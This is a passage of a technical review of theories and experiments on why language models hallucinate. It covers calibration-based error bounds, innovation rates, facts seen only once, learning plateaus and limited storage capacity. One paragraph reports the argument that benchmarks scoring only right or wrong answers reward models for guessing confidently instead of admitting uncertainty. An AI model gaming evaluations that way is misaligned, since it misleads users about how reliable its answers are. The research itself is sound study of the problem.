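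The inequality applies, for example, to the birthday of a person who is not in the training data, which has 364 wrong answers and one right one. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date, including the true one. Its misclassification rate is 50%, which makes the bound 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%. A random guess is wrong 364 times out of 365, which is also 99.7%.

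The inequality also covers errors that aren't caused by missing facts. A trigram model can't use the pronoun in "She lost it and was completely out of" to choose between "her mind" and "his mind", because the pronoun is too far back. If "He" and "She" are equally common and these are the only two continuations, the model must be wrong at least half the time, no matter how much data it is trained on.

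Letter counting is a similar case. In ten attempts to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3", probably in part because it reads tokens instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons step by step, spelled the word out and found the single D. In the later version of their paper, Kalai and colleagues suggest that invented references also come from a poor representation, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database.

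### Questions and "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues extend Kalai and Vempala's theorem to cover questions and admissions of ignorance, which matter a great deal for a chatbot. Each question has its own set of valid and wrong answers, and the model's error rate is an average over questions, weighted by how often people ask them. The term |V|/|E| becomes the largest number of valid answers to any question divided by the smallest number of wrong answers to any question.

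Their theorem on arbitrary facts assumes that each question has one correct answer, picked uniformly at random and independently of all the others. The training text gives this answer with some probability that can vary from question to question, and otherwise contains "I don't know", which always counts as valid. The singleton rate is the number of questions answered exactly once, divided by the number N of training examples. Replies of "I don't know" don't count as answers. With a probability of at least 99%,

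error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. For birthdays, 2/|E| is only 0.5%. The corresponding term in Kalai and Vempala's 99% bound would be 300/364, or 82%, which is too large for the bound to be of any use. The new theorem is therefore a real improvement for questions with a few hundred possible answers.

The lower bound on the error rate is only useful for large training sets, because it subtracts a term that shrinks as the number of training examples, N, grows. That term is 90% for 10,000 examples, 12% for a million and 1.5% for 100 million. With a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration, the guaranteed minimum error rate on birthdays is about 8% for a million examples and 18% for 100 million.

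If the training data never mention someone's birthday, the trained model can't depend on the date, so the proof can treat the true date as if it were picked after training. The model's expected misclassification rate on that question is then exactly one half, whichever dates it accepts or rejects. Doubling this rate and adding up over all the questions the training data don't answer gives the missing mass, which the singleton rate estimates.

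Adding examples of "I don't know" to the training data doesn't solve the problem, because a calibrated model produces that phrase about as often as it appears in the data. People who write an obituary usually know the date of birth, so they include it. A model that imitates such texts will also give a date, even if the right one was missing from its training data. To avoid the error, the model would have to decline when it lacks the information itself, and ordinary text doesn't show when the model lacks it.

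The theorem also includes a nearly matching upper limit on the error rate. A learner that memorizes every answer in the data, declines as often as the source, and otherwise guesses uniformly is perfectly calibrated. Its error rate is at most slightly above the singleton rate.

### Why training should produce calibration

These bounds matter only if real models are close to calibrated. Kalai and colleagues' argument about scaling probabilities up or down together suggests that training should make δ small.

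The calculation is short. Let T be the set of statements the model accepts, with a total probability of g(T) in the model and p(T) in the source. Multiply the model's probabilities for these statements by s, then rescale all its probabilities so that they add up to 1. Apart from a constant, the expected loss becomes

L(s) = −p(T) ln s + ln(s · g(T) + 1 − g(T))

At s = 1, the slope of the loss is g(T) − p(T), and its absolute value is δ. If the model gives the accepted statements a total probability of 50% and they make up 60% of the source, the slope is −0.1, so increasing s a little would reduce the loss. If the model is flexible enough to make this adjustment, δ must be zero at a minimum of the loss.

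This requirement is much weaker than Kalai and Vempala's calibration because it compares only two totals at a single threshold. A uniform distribution over all statements satisfies it. Anyone with access to the model's probabilities can estimate δ by checking how often training texts and the model's own texts exceed the threshold.

The argument has a gap because it concerns the expected loss on new text from the source, while training reduces the loss on a finite dataset. A model that sees the same data many times can reduce its training loss by memorizing, while its probabilities for new text can get worse. This happened in the biography experiment, where the model became overconfident about people it had never seen. The argument is more convincing for a large model that sees most of its training text only a few times.

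Evidence of calibration in a full-size model is encouraging but indirect. OpenAI found that GPT-4's probabilities on a multiple-choice exam were well calibrated after pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text, and less so after reinforcement learning. But Kalai and Vempala point out that choosing among the letters A to D is quite different from writing statements of fact.

A finished product can still avoid hallucination. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that combines a database of questions and answers with a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. It never hallucinates, but it is not calibrated in their sense. Developers can move a pretrained model in this direction through further training.

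Kalai and colleagues think that evaluations discourage models from saying "I don't know". Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only help. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers as either right or wrong. In the later version of their paper, they tested a safeguard in which the model answers only when two attempts agree. It reduced Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on factual questions from 71% to 61%, but raised the model's score when the question stated that declining would earn half a point. They therefore propose that benchmarks state how they score errors. They concede that existing tests are more realistic in one respect, since ordinary users rarely specify how confident an answer should be. This argument explains why errors might survive later training, but not why pretrained models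 make them.

### Giving up calibration is not enough

Das and Srivastava show that making a model less calibrated does not by itself prevent errors. Suppose the missing mass is 20%, but a model gives unseen statements 60% of its probability. Its miscalibration is then about 40%, and Kalai and Vempala's bound falls below zero. The model is still wrong nearly 60% of the time, because almost all unseen statements are false.

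Das and Srivastava therefore look at a simpler quantity, the innovation rate, which is the total probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. A model that hallucinates must have an innovation rate above zero, since all the statements in its data are true. Conversely, a model with an innovation rate above zero almost certainly hallucinates. Any unseen statement to which it gives probability is false with probability at least 1 − K/|U|, where K is the largest possible number of facts and |U| is the number of unseen statements.

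They also prove a bound on how often this happens. For any failure probability d greater than K/|U|, the following holds with a probability of at least 1 − d:

hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/(d · |U|))

If there are 10,000 unseen statements for every possible fact, then with 99% probability at least 99% of the model's new statements are false. This holds whether or not the model is calibrated, because it depends only on two of the earlier premises, that facts are rare and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true.

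A second bound is more certain but much weaker. With probability at least 1 − K/|U|, the hallucination rate is at least the innovation rate divided by K + 1. If a model spreads its probability thinly over unseen statements, some of it falls on falsehoods because there are too few facts to absorb it all, and if the model concentrates on one unseen statement, that statement is almost certainly false. With a million facts, the bound is only about a millionth of the innovation rate, so it shows that some errors occur but not that they are common.

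In this account, calibration is one reason a model makes new statements. If there is any missing mass, at least one unseen statement occurs in the source. The group containing that statement then has an average frequency above zero, so a calibrated model must give that statement some probability. Giving up calibration lets a model avoid hallucination only if it also stops making statements that aren't in its data, as the reciting model does.

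The bounds based on the innovation rate also do not depend on the size of the training set, so no amount of data can eliminate hallucination in a model that still makes new statements. Kalai and Vempala's earlier bound leaves open the possibility that enough data could. Without the premise that unseen statements have equal expected frequencies, its error term grows with the size of the training set. With 10,000 unseen statements per fact, the bound becomes useless at about 10,000 training documents.

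More data can still help, because the model then needs to go beyond the statements it has seen less often. In the source with a million rare facts, ten million statements reduced the missing mass to 2.7%, and a calibrated model would make up correspondingly less. But the statements it did make up would be about as unreliable as before. Das and Srivastava suggest that the same applies to systems that look up documents before answering. The documents add to the known statements, but the system can still write something found in neither the documents nor the training data.

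This argument depends on the facts being arbitrary. A model that has learned arithmetic can write many correct inequalities that no one has written down. It would have a high innovation rate but a low hallucination rate, because the premise that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true doesn't hold for arithmetic. A general-purpose model's innovation rate is therefore a poor measure of its hallucinations unless one can separate arbitrary facts from systematic ones.

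Das and Srivastava tested a case that partly breaks this premise. They trained simple models, which predict each word from the one to six words before it, on 2,350 customer reviews. A human and four language models judged whether the generated texts could be reviews. The share of texts judged not to be reviews closely followed the share that was new. This is limited evidence, since such models rarely generalize well and the judges assessed whether a text could pass as a review, not whether it was true. Das and Srivastava also note that feedback on a model's outputs might allow it to make new statements without hallucinating, because the feedback would give it information about truth that the training text lacks.

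## What trained language models show about rare facts and early guesses

Kalai and Vempala's bound implies that a well-calibrated model should write more falsehoods when more of its training statements concern facts that appear only once, and experiments can test this.

Miao and Kearns (2026), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, first tested this on bigram models, which predict each item from only the one before it. They trained each model on 10,000 film records, which list an actor, a co-star, a movie, a director, a genre and a year. They copied each record a random number of times, then sampled the training data from the enlarged collection. They drew the number of copies from a Pareto distribution, which gives most records few copies and a few records very many. By changing the shape of this distribution, they varied the share of records that appeared once in the training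 data from 0% to 100%.

The hallucination rate rose roughly linearly with the share of records seen once, from about 0% to about 50%. At the upper end, the bound would require a calibrated model to hallucinate nearly all the time. The bigram models hallucinated much less than that because their miscalibration also increased with the share of records seen once. Presumably they often reproduced training records when a calibrated model would have generated new ones. Miao and Kearns used the inequality as a guide to the direction of each effect rather than testing it strictly, because the size of the effects varied considerably between models and datasets.

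The increase may also be due to greater variety in the training data. A bigram model errs by splicing records together. If two films have the same genre, for example, it can end one film's record with the other film's year. More distinct records create more ways to do this. A training set of 10,000 records contains 10,000 distinct ones if each appears once, but at most 5,000 if each appears at least twice. Variety therefore changed along with the share of records seen once, and it alone could have produced more errors.

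### Repeating a few examples

Miao and Kearns also fine-tuned four small transformers (two T5 and two GPT-2 models) on invented biographies. They kept the number of training examples at 10,000 and varied the share of biographies seen once from 15.5% to 99.8%. Models trained with a lower share of these biographies hallucinated less when writing freely. They also learned faster and made fewer errors when asked to complete a sentence about a particular person.

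This agrees with the bound, but we would also expect it if the models simply needed to see each person more often. In a training set of fixed size, when a smaller share of biographies appears only once, the average person appears more often. In Zucchet and colleagues' experiments, the plateau was shorter when there were fewer people to learn about.

Another experiment kept the share fixed at 27.65% and changed the calibration. Two-thirds of the way through training, Miao and Kearns began repeating a random 5% of the examples ten times. In T5-Small, miscalibration rose and the hallucination rate fell by about 40%. The error rate on prompted questions stayed roughly constant, whereas it kept falling in a normal run, so the model ended up less accurate on these questions than it would have been with normal training.

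In the GPT-2 models, by contrast, late repetition increased hallucination, while repetition at the start of training reduced it by 8–10%. Repeating examples at both stages had little effect on any of the four models. GPT-2 is closer in design to current chatbots than T5 is, so the 40% reduction is probably a poor guide to how well the method would work on them.

These mixed results are consistent with the theorem, because miscalibration lowers the minimum hallucination rate but not necessarily the actual one. Repetition helps if it shifts probability from new statements to familiar ones. Miao and Kearns think this happened in T5, and they warn that a model might then produce the repeated facts too often. They expect repeating facts seen once to work better than repeating random examples, but have not tested this.

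### When new statements can be true

In scientific research, a statement that is missing from the training data may be a discovery. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* therefore drops the premise that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, and assumes instead that the data identify a set of candidates, each true with a probability between α and β. A model that guesses among these candidates should make between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β) discoveries per hallucination. That is one discovery per hallucination if every candidate has a 50% chance of being true, and one for every nine hallucinations if each has a 10% chance.

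The researchers fine-tuned two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b-it, to propose the chemical formula of a material with given properties. The training data came from a November 2024 copy of a materials database. A proposal counted as a discovery if it exactly matched a material that first appeared in the September 2025 copy. Here "seen once" describes a combination of elements, such as iron and oxygen, rather than a single fact. Both models made more discoveries when more of the combinations in their training data appeared only once. The same was true in a second task, editing DNA sequences.

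For gpt-oss-20b, the researchers also counted errors on materials held out from the 2024 copy. Discoveries and hallucinations both increased with the share of combinations seen once.

They then ruled out variety as the explanation for the discoveries. They kept the data at 10,000 examples from 5,000 combinations of elements, and raised from 0% to 40% the share of examples whose combination appeared only once. The model still made more discoveries. This only partly addresses the problem with the bigram experiment, because the control measured discoveries, not hallucinations.

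In another test, the model trained on the same data three or five times instead of once. As the share of combinations appearing once in the data rose, the model's calibration error grew and its discoveries no longer increased. This is consistent with the theory, in which calibration error weakens the link between facts that appear once and new statements.

### Facts a model has seen but cannot state

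The bound covers only facts missing from the training data, but models also get many of the facts they have seen wrong. Older experiments measured how much repetition models need. In a 2024 installment of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li found that models could store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times, but only about 1 bit after seeing it 100 times. In *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph* (2024), Hron and colleagues trained models on a database of facts, so they knew exactly what each model had seen. To get the hallucination rate on those facts down to 5%, they needed a model about ten times the size usually considered optimal.

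*LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data, on names that appear exactly once in that data. Another language model wrote multiple-choice questions from the passages containing these names. The OLMo models expressed only about 54% of these rare facts in their answers, while a linear classifier using their internal states scored 84%. The gap was smaller in larger models.

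The theorem leaves open how often a model fails to learn a fact from a single mention, and these figures give a partial answer. Many facts mentioned once seem to leave a trace in the model that is too weak to determine its answer. However, a classifier may use information that the model does not, and open-ended questions would probably be harder than multiple-choice ones.

In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained models on an English Wikipedia in which they had labeled mentions of people, places and other entities, including indirect mentions such as "the team" for the Buffalo Bills. A model with a billion parameters answered 66% of questions correctly when the subject and the answer often appeared in the same passages. Its accuracy on the whole test, which consists mostly of questions about rare facts, was 7.4%.

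Larger models did better on facts whose subject and answer appeared together in at least 100 passages, but hardly better on rarer facts. Most of these rarer facts are probably in the training data, although a passage can mention two names without stating how they are related.

Other studies find that models are more reliable on common facts. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found this link in early checkpoints (saved copies) of OLMo, and it grew stronger as training continued. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) asked models who wrote academic papers and found fewer invented authors for papers with more citations. Citation counts only roughly indicate how often a paper appears in the training data, but they correlated with how often its title appeared in a large text collection.

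How often models hallucinate varies with the relation being asked about, as well as with how frequent the fact is. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) compared relations by how well a linear formula can convert a model's representation of the subject into its representation of the answer. The better the formula worked, the more often four chat models invented an answer about an unknown subject instead of declining to answer, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84. The invented answers for these relations were also more often of the right kind. Missing data alone can't explain these differences, because all the subjects were unknown to the models.

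### From common words to facts

The early population guesses in small models raise the question of whether models trained on ordinary text go through the same stage. Researchers have long known that these models learn short word patterns before longer ones. In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen trained a 124-million-parameter model five times. After 100 steps, 99.8% of the tokens it wrote were "the", a comma or a period. Around step 1,000, its predictions were closest to the frequencies of single tokens. They then became closest to the statistics of two-token sequences, then of three, four and five tokens.

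A model that relies on five-word patterns predicts each word from the four before it, so it will often make population guesses. In "James Frida Zhu is a native of", those four words are "is a native of". The name is too far back to affect the prediction, which depends only on how often each city follows that phrase. Those frequencies are the population statistics for birthplaces. But in "the capital of France is", the last four words include the subject, so a five-word pattern is enough to give the correct answer. The order in which models learn word patterns therefore suggests an early stage of population guessing for some wordings but not for others.

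*LensLapse* (Okada, Sakai and Watanabe, 2026) presents a tool that shows what a model would predict at each layer and at many points in training. In a demonstration on 16 prompts with Pythia-70M, five common tokens, such as the comma and "the", accounted for 67% of all predictions across layers and positions at step 64, and 36% by step 512. The model learned to complete a simple line of code by step 1,000 and learned facts later.

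For the prompt "The capital of Japan is the city of", "Tokyo" first became the most likely token at step 8,000 but did not remain so. It ranked first at only 10 of the 38 checkpoints. Its probability was 3.0% at step 32,000 and 8.2% at the end of training.

During part of this time, "Tokyo" competed with "the", a common token but not a city. The example therefore shows that a fact replaced a general word statistic. It doesn't show whether the model went through a stage in which it gave many cities a high probability without favoring the correct one. Testing that would require tracking the probabilities of other capitals as well.

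Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Time Course MechInterp*, tested OLMo-7B on 160 well-known facts at 40 checkpoints. The model reached 80% accuracy at about step 25,000 when the answer was a place or similar category, and at about step 70,000 when it was a person's name. When the right name was not yet the model's top answer, it was often among the top ten. They conclude that the model had already found the relevant candidates and still had to learn to rank them.

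This would fit a model that learns the kind of answer first, but they do not report whether the other candidates were also names of directors, authors or chief executives. Their analysis of the model's attention heads shows no clear order either. The number of heads specialized in a relation rose from 8 to 78, and the number specialized in single facts from 11 to 99. But the model had already seen 20 billion tokens by the first checkpoint, so they would have missed any earlier order.

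### Choosing the more familiar name

The clearest evidence from larger models comes from questions that offer two answers. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. OLMo 2's training text mentions France about three times as often as Brazil, so a model that picks the name that appears more often gives the wrong answer.

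They tried to predict each model's choices from three quantities: how often the training text had mentioned each name so far, which name came first in the question, and the true values. After 9 billion tokens of training, name frequency best predicted the 32-billion-parameter model's choices in 15 of 18 versions of the task, including eight of the nine that asked for the smaller value, where the more familiar name is usually wrong. The model was therefore unlikely to be using partial knowledge of the facts.

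Later in training, models tended to favor the name in a particular position in the question. They learned the correct comparison last, after about 400 billion tokens in the 32-billion-parameter model and a trillion in the 13-billion-parameter model. The two smaller models never learned it for the question about country size, so an early shortcut can last until the end of training.

Chan and colleagues also trained small models on text in which all countries appeared about equally often. The early preference for familiar names became much weaker, which suggests that uneven frequencies cause it. However, selecting the text this way also changes its topics, and the researchers could not control for that.

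These results show that large models can rely on a name's frequency before they use facts. But that frequency includes every mention of the name, so the early behavior of the OLMo models is closer to the fallback on overall token frequency that Liu, Arora and colleagues found than to a population guess.

### Recognizing a fact before recalling it

A model can know something about a subject and still answer a question about it wrongly. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, fine-tuned eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for an invented disease. The models learned to judge whether a proposed answer was correct before they could produce the correct one. At some points, their accuracy in judging answers was well above chance, but they could recall almost none.

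A model that has learned only the population statistics could not tell a true answer from an equally common false one, because it gives both the same probability. But a small amount of information about individuals is enough to make the true answer more likely. Suppose a model has 50 possible birthplaces to choose from and gives the true one ten times the probability of each of the others. The true birthplace then has a probability of 10/59, or 17%, so a birthplace drawn from these probabilities is wrong 83% of the time. If the model instead chooses between the true birthplace and one false one, in proportion to their probabilities, it is right 91% of the time.

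Early wrong answers can therefore look like population guesses even when the model has already learned something about the person. Training loss is not a reliable way to detect this. Davidson and colleagues found that it fell steadily while the gap between judging facts and recalling them opened and then closed. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) reports an even larger mismatch in a one-billion-parameter Llama model that continued training on the same documents for 100 passes. The model kept getting better at predicting the text, but its recall of facts peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed.

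A model may still partly store facts it can no longer recall. When Davidson and colleagues continued training their models on unrelated facts, the models' recall fell sharply, but their ability to judge answers declined much less.

Gottesman and colleagues tested their billion-parameter model every 20,000 steps and counted the facts it had gained or lost since the previous test. They grouped the facts by how often the training text mentioned them between tests. The model learned 8% of the rarest facts, those with 1 to 10 mentions, and forgot 5.2% of the facts with more than 1,000 mentions. Frequency therefore strongly influences what a model learns but does not determine it.

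Some of these gains and losses could be changes in the model's guesses. A guess about someone's country or religion has a fair chance of being right. If the model's most common guess changes from France to Germany, the model will seem to have learned the nationality of many Germans and forgotten that of many French people. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) notes that models can make educated guesses, so it measures how recall changes with the number of times a model has seen a fact instead of looking for when the model learns it.

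### A direct test of early wrong answers

No published study appears to have compared the early wrong answers of a model trained on ordinary text with the population statistics of the relation. The closest is *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026), which tests whether each of 37,571 wrong answers from 757 fine-tuned models matches possible sources of error, such as the most frequent answer or the answers for the most similar subjects. But these answers come from the end of fine-tuning, so they don't show what happens early in pretraining.

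A direct test could work as follows:

1. Choose relations with a single correct answer per subject, and count how often each answer occurs in the text the model has seen up to each checkpoint.
2. At closely spaced checkpoints, starting near the beginning of training, record the probability of every candidate answer for many subjects.
3. Compare these probabilities with the population statistics of the relation, the overall frequencies of the same words, and a uniform distribution over the candidates.
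4. Repeat the comparison separately for common subjects, rare subjects and invented names.

Recording the probabilities as well as the answers is important. In the earlier example of 1,000 people, 300 were born in one large city and the rest were spread evenly over 49 others. The table shows the wrong answers that three ways of guessing would produce.

| How the model guesses | Wrong answers | Share naming the large city |
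|---|---|---|
| Random draws from the population statistics | 900 | 23% |
| Always the most common answer | 700 | 100% |
| Random draws from all 50 cities equally | 980 | 1.4% |

Even in the top row, the share is 23% rather than 30%, because the large city is the correct answer for people born there. Simply comparing wrong answers with population statistics would therefore show a mismatch even for a model that guesses exactly from those statistics.

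The test also has to show that the guesses don't depend on the subject. One way is to shuffle the wrong answers among the subjects, as the fine-tuning study does for one of its baselines. If, for example, the original answers match the subjects' home regions better than the shuffled ones do, the model is using information about the subjects. Birthplaces are a difficult case because nationality can often be guessed from a name. Birthdays are easier because the day of the year is almost unrelated to the name.

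If the model makes population guesses first, its probabilities should approach the population statistics before it favors the true answers. This stage would be absent if the model went straight from predicting common words to predicting correct answers. The result could well differ between subjects. A model may learn the capital of France before it learns how common different capitals are, and still make population guesses about obscure places much later.

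Much of the necessary material already exists, since Gottesman and colleagues released their labeled training text and checkpoints for every 1,000 steps. Studying the earliest stage may require new training runs. Chan and colleagues had to repeat the first 1,000 training steps of a one-billion-parameter OLMo model to see when the preference for familiar names began.

### Three wrong birthdays

DeepSeek-V3 gave three wrong birthdays for Adam Kalai, but individual errors like these reveal little about their cause. If a model picks three dates at random from the whole year, there is a 98% chance that they are all wrong and all different. We would expect this result whether the birthday was missing from the training data or was there but the model had not learned it.

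The model might even have learned something about the date. Suppose it gave the true birthday a probability of 5%, which is 18 times the probability under uniform guessing. Three random draws would still all miss the date 86% of the time. It would take about 60 draws to reduce the chance of missing it every time to 5%.

The particular dates don't help much either in determining whether the true birthday was missing from the training data or just not learned. One of them, 1 January, is a common placeholder in records that give only a year, so the model may have produced it because it occurs often in text, which could happen in either case. The dates could also belong to other people with similar names.

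Other errors about the same person depend more clearly on who the person is. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation, all three invented one. The titles were about machine learning or algorithms for learning and playing games, which is close to his actual field. The chatbots had evidently narrowed down the kind of dissertation he might have written, whereas a guess based only on population statistics could have been about any topic.

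Finding the cause of the wrong birthdays would require searching the training data for the true date and comparing its probability with that of other dates. The search would have to cover many people, because a single birthday could be an exception. DeepSeek has not published the model's training data, so outsiders cannot do this.

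## Where the two explanations agree and where they differ

A model on the plateau is calibrated in Kalai and Vempala's sense. The small world of 1,000 people has 4,000 questions with 50 possible answers each, which makes 200,000 plausible statements, of which 4,000 are true. Suppose someone repeatedly picks a person and an attribute at random and lets the model fill in the answer. A model that knows only the population statistics produces each statement with probability 1/200,000. In the source, each true statement has a frequency of 1/4,000 and the others never occur, so the average frequency is also 1/200,000. The definition requires only that these two values match, so the model's miscalibration is zero even though 98% of its statements are false.

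A model that has learned every fact is calibrated, like the plateau model, but makes no errors. Both models can come from the same training run on the same text. If that text contains all 4,000 facts, the missing mass is zero, and the bound doesn't require either model to make errors. The bound sets only a minimum error rate for a calibrated model, and the plateau model's error rate is 98 percentage points above that minimum.

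Kalai and Vempala's argument applies even to a model that predicts text as accurately as its data allow. The plateau model predicts badly, with a loss of 3.91 when the same data would allow a loss of zero. Better prediction removes the plateau model's errors, but not errors about facts missing from the data.

Whether the plateau model counts as calibrated also depends on how we group the statements. If 300 of the 1,000 people come from one large city, a plateau model that gives only birthplaces is still calibrated. Its statements form two groups, those that name the large city and those that don't, and the average frequency is right in both. But if each person also appears a slightly different number of times, each person's statements form separate groups, and the model's miscalibration is about 42% under the exact definition. Kalai and Vempala's version with a fixed number of groups averages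 over many people, so with ten groups the miscalibration is only a few percent.

### A world with missing facts

Now suppose the training text consists of about 6,400 statements drawn at random from the 4,000 facts. About 800 facts never appear, so the missing mass is 20%. On the plateau, the model is wrong 98% of the time, whether or not the text contained the fact.

After enough training, the model has learned the 3,200 facts in the text, and the learning-order explanation predicts no further errors on those. The model can only guess among 50 answers for each of the 800 missing facts, so its overall error rate is 20% × 98%, or 19.6%. Training has removed four-fifths of the errors, and more training on the same text can't remove the rest.

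This figure comes from a direct calculation. Kalai and Vempala's 99% guarantee is useless here, because with only 49 falsehoods for every fact its correction term is more than 600%.

### An inequality that covers both cases

The more general inequality by Kalai and colleagues, which treats a model as a classifier of true and false statements, does apply to the plateau. The calculation is the same as for the missing birthdays. The plateau model gives every answer a probability of 1/50, just below the threshold of 1/49, so as a classifier it rejects them all. The inequality then implies an error rate of at least 1 − 1/49, or just under 98%, and the actual rate is 98%.

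The inequality holds at every moment of training, but it doesn't explain why a model fails to separate true statements from false ones. One reason is missing facts, and another is what Kalai and colleagues call a poor model, where either no setting of the weights would give the right answers or such a setting exists but the model hasn't reached it. The plateau is an example of the latter, since the same network gets every answer right after more training.

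Das and Srivastava's innovation rate also describes the plateau without explaining it. When the training text contains every fact, the plateau model still gives 98% of its probability to statements outside the text, all of which are false.

### Too little storage

A network too small to hold all the facts can make the same errors as a model on the plateau, but permanently. Nichani and colleagues calculated that a single d × d matrix can store a number of associations roughly proportional to d², its number of weights, if names and answers have random vectors. It could store only d if the vectors were at exactly right angles to each other. In experiments with one-layer transformers of many shapes, they found that the largest set of random facts each could learn with at least 99% accuracy grew in proportion to the number of parameters.

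They also proved that a model with too little storage can't avoid errors. Suppose each question has M equally likely answers and the model has B bits of storage. One answer takes log₂ M bits, so there is room for B/log₂ M of them. If we rank the questions from most to least common, the expected loss is at least

ln M × (combined frequency of all questions that don't fit)

In the small world, each answer takes 5.64 bits, so all 4,000 facts need about 22,600 bits. A model with half that storage has room for 2,000 facts. If all facts are equally common, its loss can't fall below 1.96, which is half the no-knowledge baseline. If the frequencies follow a power law with an exponent of 1, the rarer 2,000 facts make up 7.8% of the questions, and the minimum loss is 0.31. A model can reach this minimum by storing the 2,000 more common facts and guessing the rest from population statistics. Longer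 training would not replace those guesses with stored facts.

A model that is short of storage can still store the population statistics, because they take up little space. Another bound by Nichani and colleagues counts the individual answers separately from the lists of answers that belong to each relation. For the small world and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, it gives about 22,600 bits for the individual answers and at most 1,900 for the lists. Each entry in a list helps with questions about the 20 people who share that answer, while a stored fact helps with only one question about one person. A model that minimizes its loss should therefore drop many individual facts before it drops the lists, and its errors will mostly be answers of the right kind.

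*Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) treats missing data and limited capacity as complementary explanations of hallucination. It also describes earlier work in which models abruptly changed which knowledge they stored when the mix of training data changed, because the mix determines how much each unit of storage reduces the loss.

Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, combined missing facts and limited storage in one bound. There are N questions, each with K equally likely answers. The training data contain the answers to M of them, and the model has B bits to store these. Then

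error rate ≥ (M/N) · δ(B/M) + (1 − M/N) · (1 − 1/K)

The part before the plus sign covers facts that were in the data but that the model stored imperfectly, and the part after it covers missing facts. The function δ(r) is the lowest possible error rate with r bits per fact. It is the smallest D for which

log₂ K − h(D) − D log₂(K − 1) ≤ r, with h(D) = −D log₂ D − (1 − D) log₂(1 − D)

In the world with 3,200 of its 4,000 facts in the text, about 18,100 bits are enough for perfect storage. With that much storage, the bound is 19.6%, the same as in the direct calculation. The table shows the results for half that storage, about 9,000 bits.

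| Facts in the text | Lowest error rate on these facts | Lowest error rate on all 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0% | 59% |
| 3,200 | 34% | 47% |
| 4,000 | 43% | 43% |

As the text covers more facts, overall accuracy improves, but the model gets more of the facts in the text wrong. All the facts here are equally common, so the model makes the fewest errors by storing all of them imperfectly rather than ignoring some.

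Wang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on invented facts with ten possible answers. They trained only a small set of added weights, called an adapter, and varied its size. The model made more errors on the training facts as their number grew, but with larger adapters it took more facts for errors to rise. This fits the storage explanation, but a larger adapter might also learn faster, so the experiment doesn't fully separate limited storage from slow learning. The model in the biography experiment had ample storage, so its plateau needs another explanation.

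### What each cause predicts

The three causes can produce identical wrong answers, but they respond differently to changes in training.

| Change | Facts not yet learned | Facts missing from the text | Too little storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer training on the same text | Errors fall | No change | No change once storage is full |
| More repetition of the same facts | The plateau ends sooner | No change | Repeated facts improve, perhaps at the expense of others |
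| New text about more people | The plateau gets longer | Errors fall | More facts compete for the same space |
| A different optimizer | The stage gets shorter or longer, or the order changes | No change | Little change |
| A larger model | Little change in the plateau | No change | Errors fall |
| Permission to decline | The model can't tell which questions to decline | Errors fall if the model's confidence is reliable | Errors fall, but the model also declines some questions it could have answered |

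Adding new text can supply missing facts but also slow down learning. If the source describes 128,000 people and the training text covers only half of them, adding the other half removes the missing mass. But doubling the population would also make the plateau about twice as long. In a short training run, the model could learn fewer facts than it would have without the new text. A larger model would not help much, since Zucchet and colleagues found that the plateau's length depends more on the data than on model size.

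Repeating statements doesn't supply missing facts, but it can lower the estimate of how much is missing. If someone duplicates every statement in the text with 20% missing mass, no fact appears exactly once, so the Good–Turing estimate drops from 20% to zero, although the same 800 facts are still missing. The estimate is wrong here because it assumes that every statement, including each copy, was drawn independently from the source.

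Changing only the optimizer leaves the data the same, so missing data can't explain an error that disappears with the change. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) compares models trained with three optimizers on questions about facts of very different frequencies. Models trained with stochastic gradient descent learned the rare facts poorly. Those trained with Adam did better, and those trained with Muon learned the rare facts faster still while matching Adam on the common ones. Most of Muon's advantage came from using it on the feedforward layers and on the attention matrices that determine what information a head passes on, which is where the model mainly stores its associations.

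Letting a model decline to answer helps only if its confidence differs between questions. On the plateau in the small world, every answer has a probability of 2%, so a confidence threshold would make the model decline either every question or none. After training, a calibrated model assigns a probability of almost 100% to stored facts and 2% to answers about missing facts, so the same rule can make it answer every question about a stored fact and decline the rest.

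A model with limited storage still makes some errors even if it is allowed to decline to answer. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, studied a model that rates its confidence in individual statements. They assumed that the model has seen every fact and that everything else counts as false, so it has nothing to guess. When true statements are rare and memory is limited, the model minimizes its loss by giving the same high confidence to all the facts and some falsehoods, and zero confidence to the other falsehoods. It then can't decline the falsehoods it rates highly without also declining facts.

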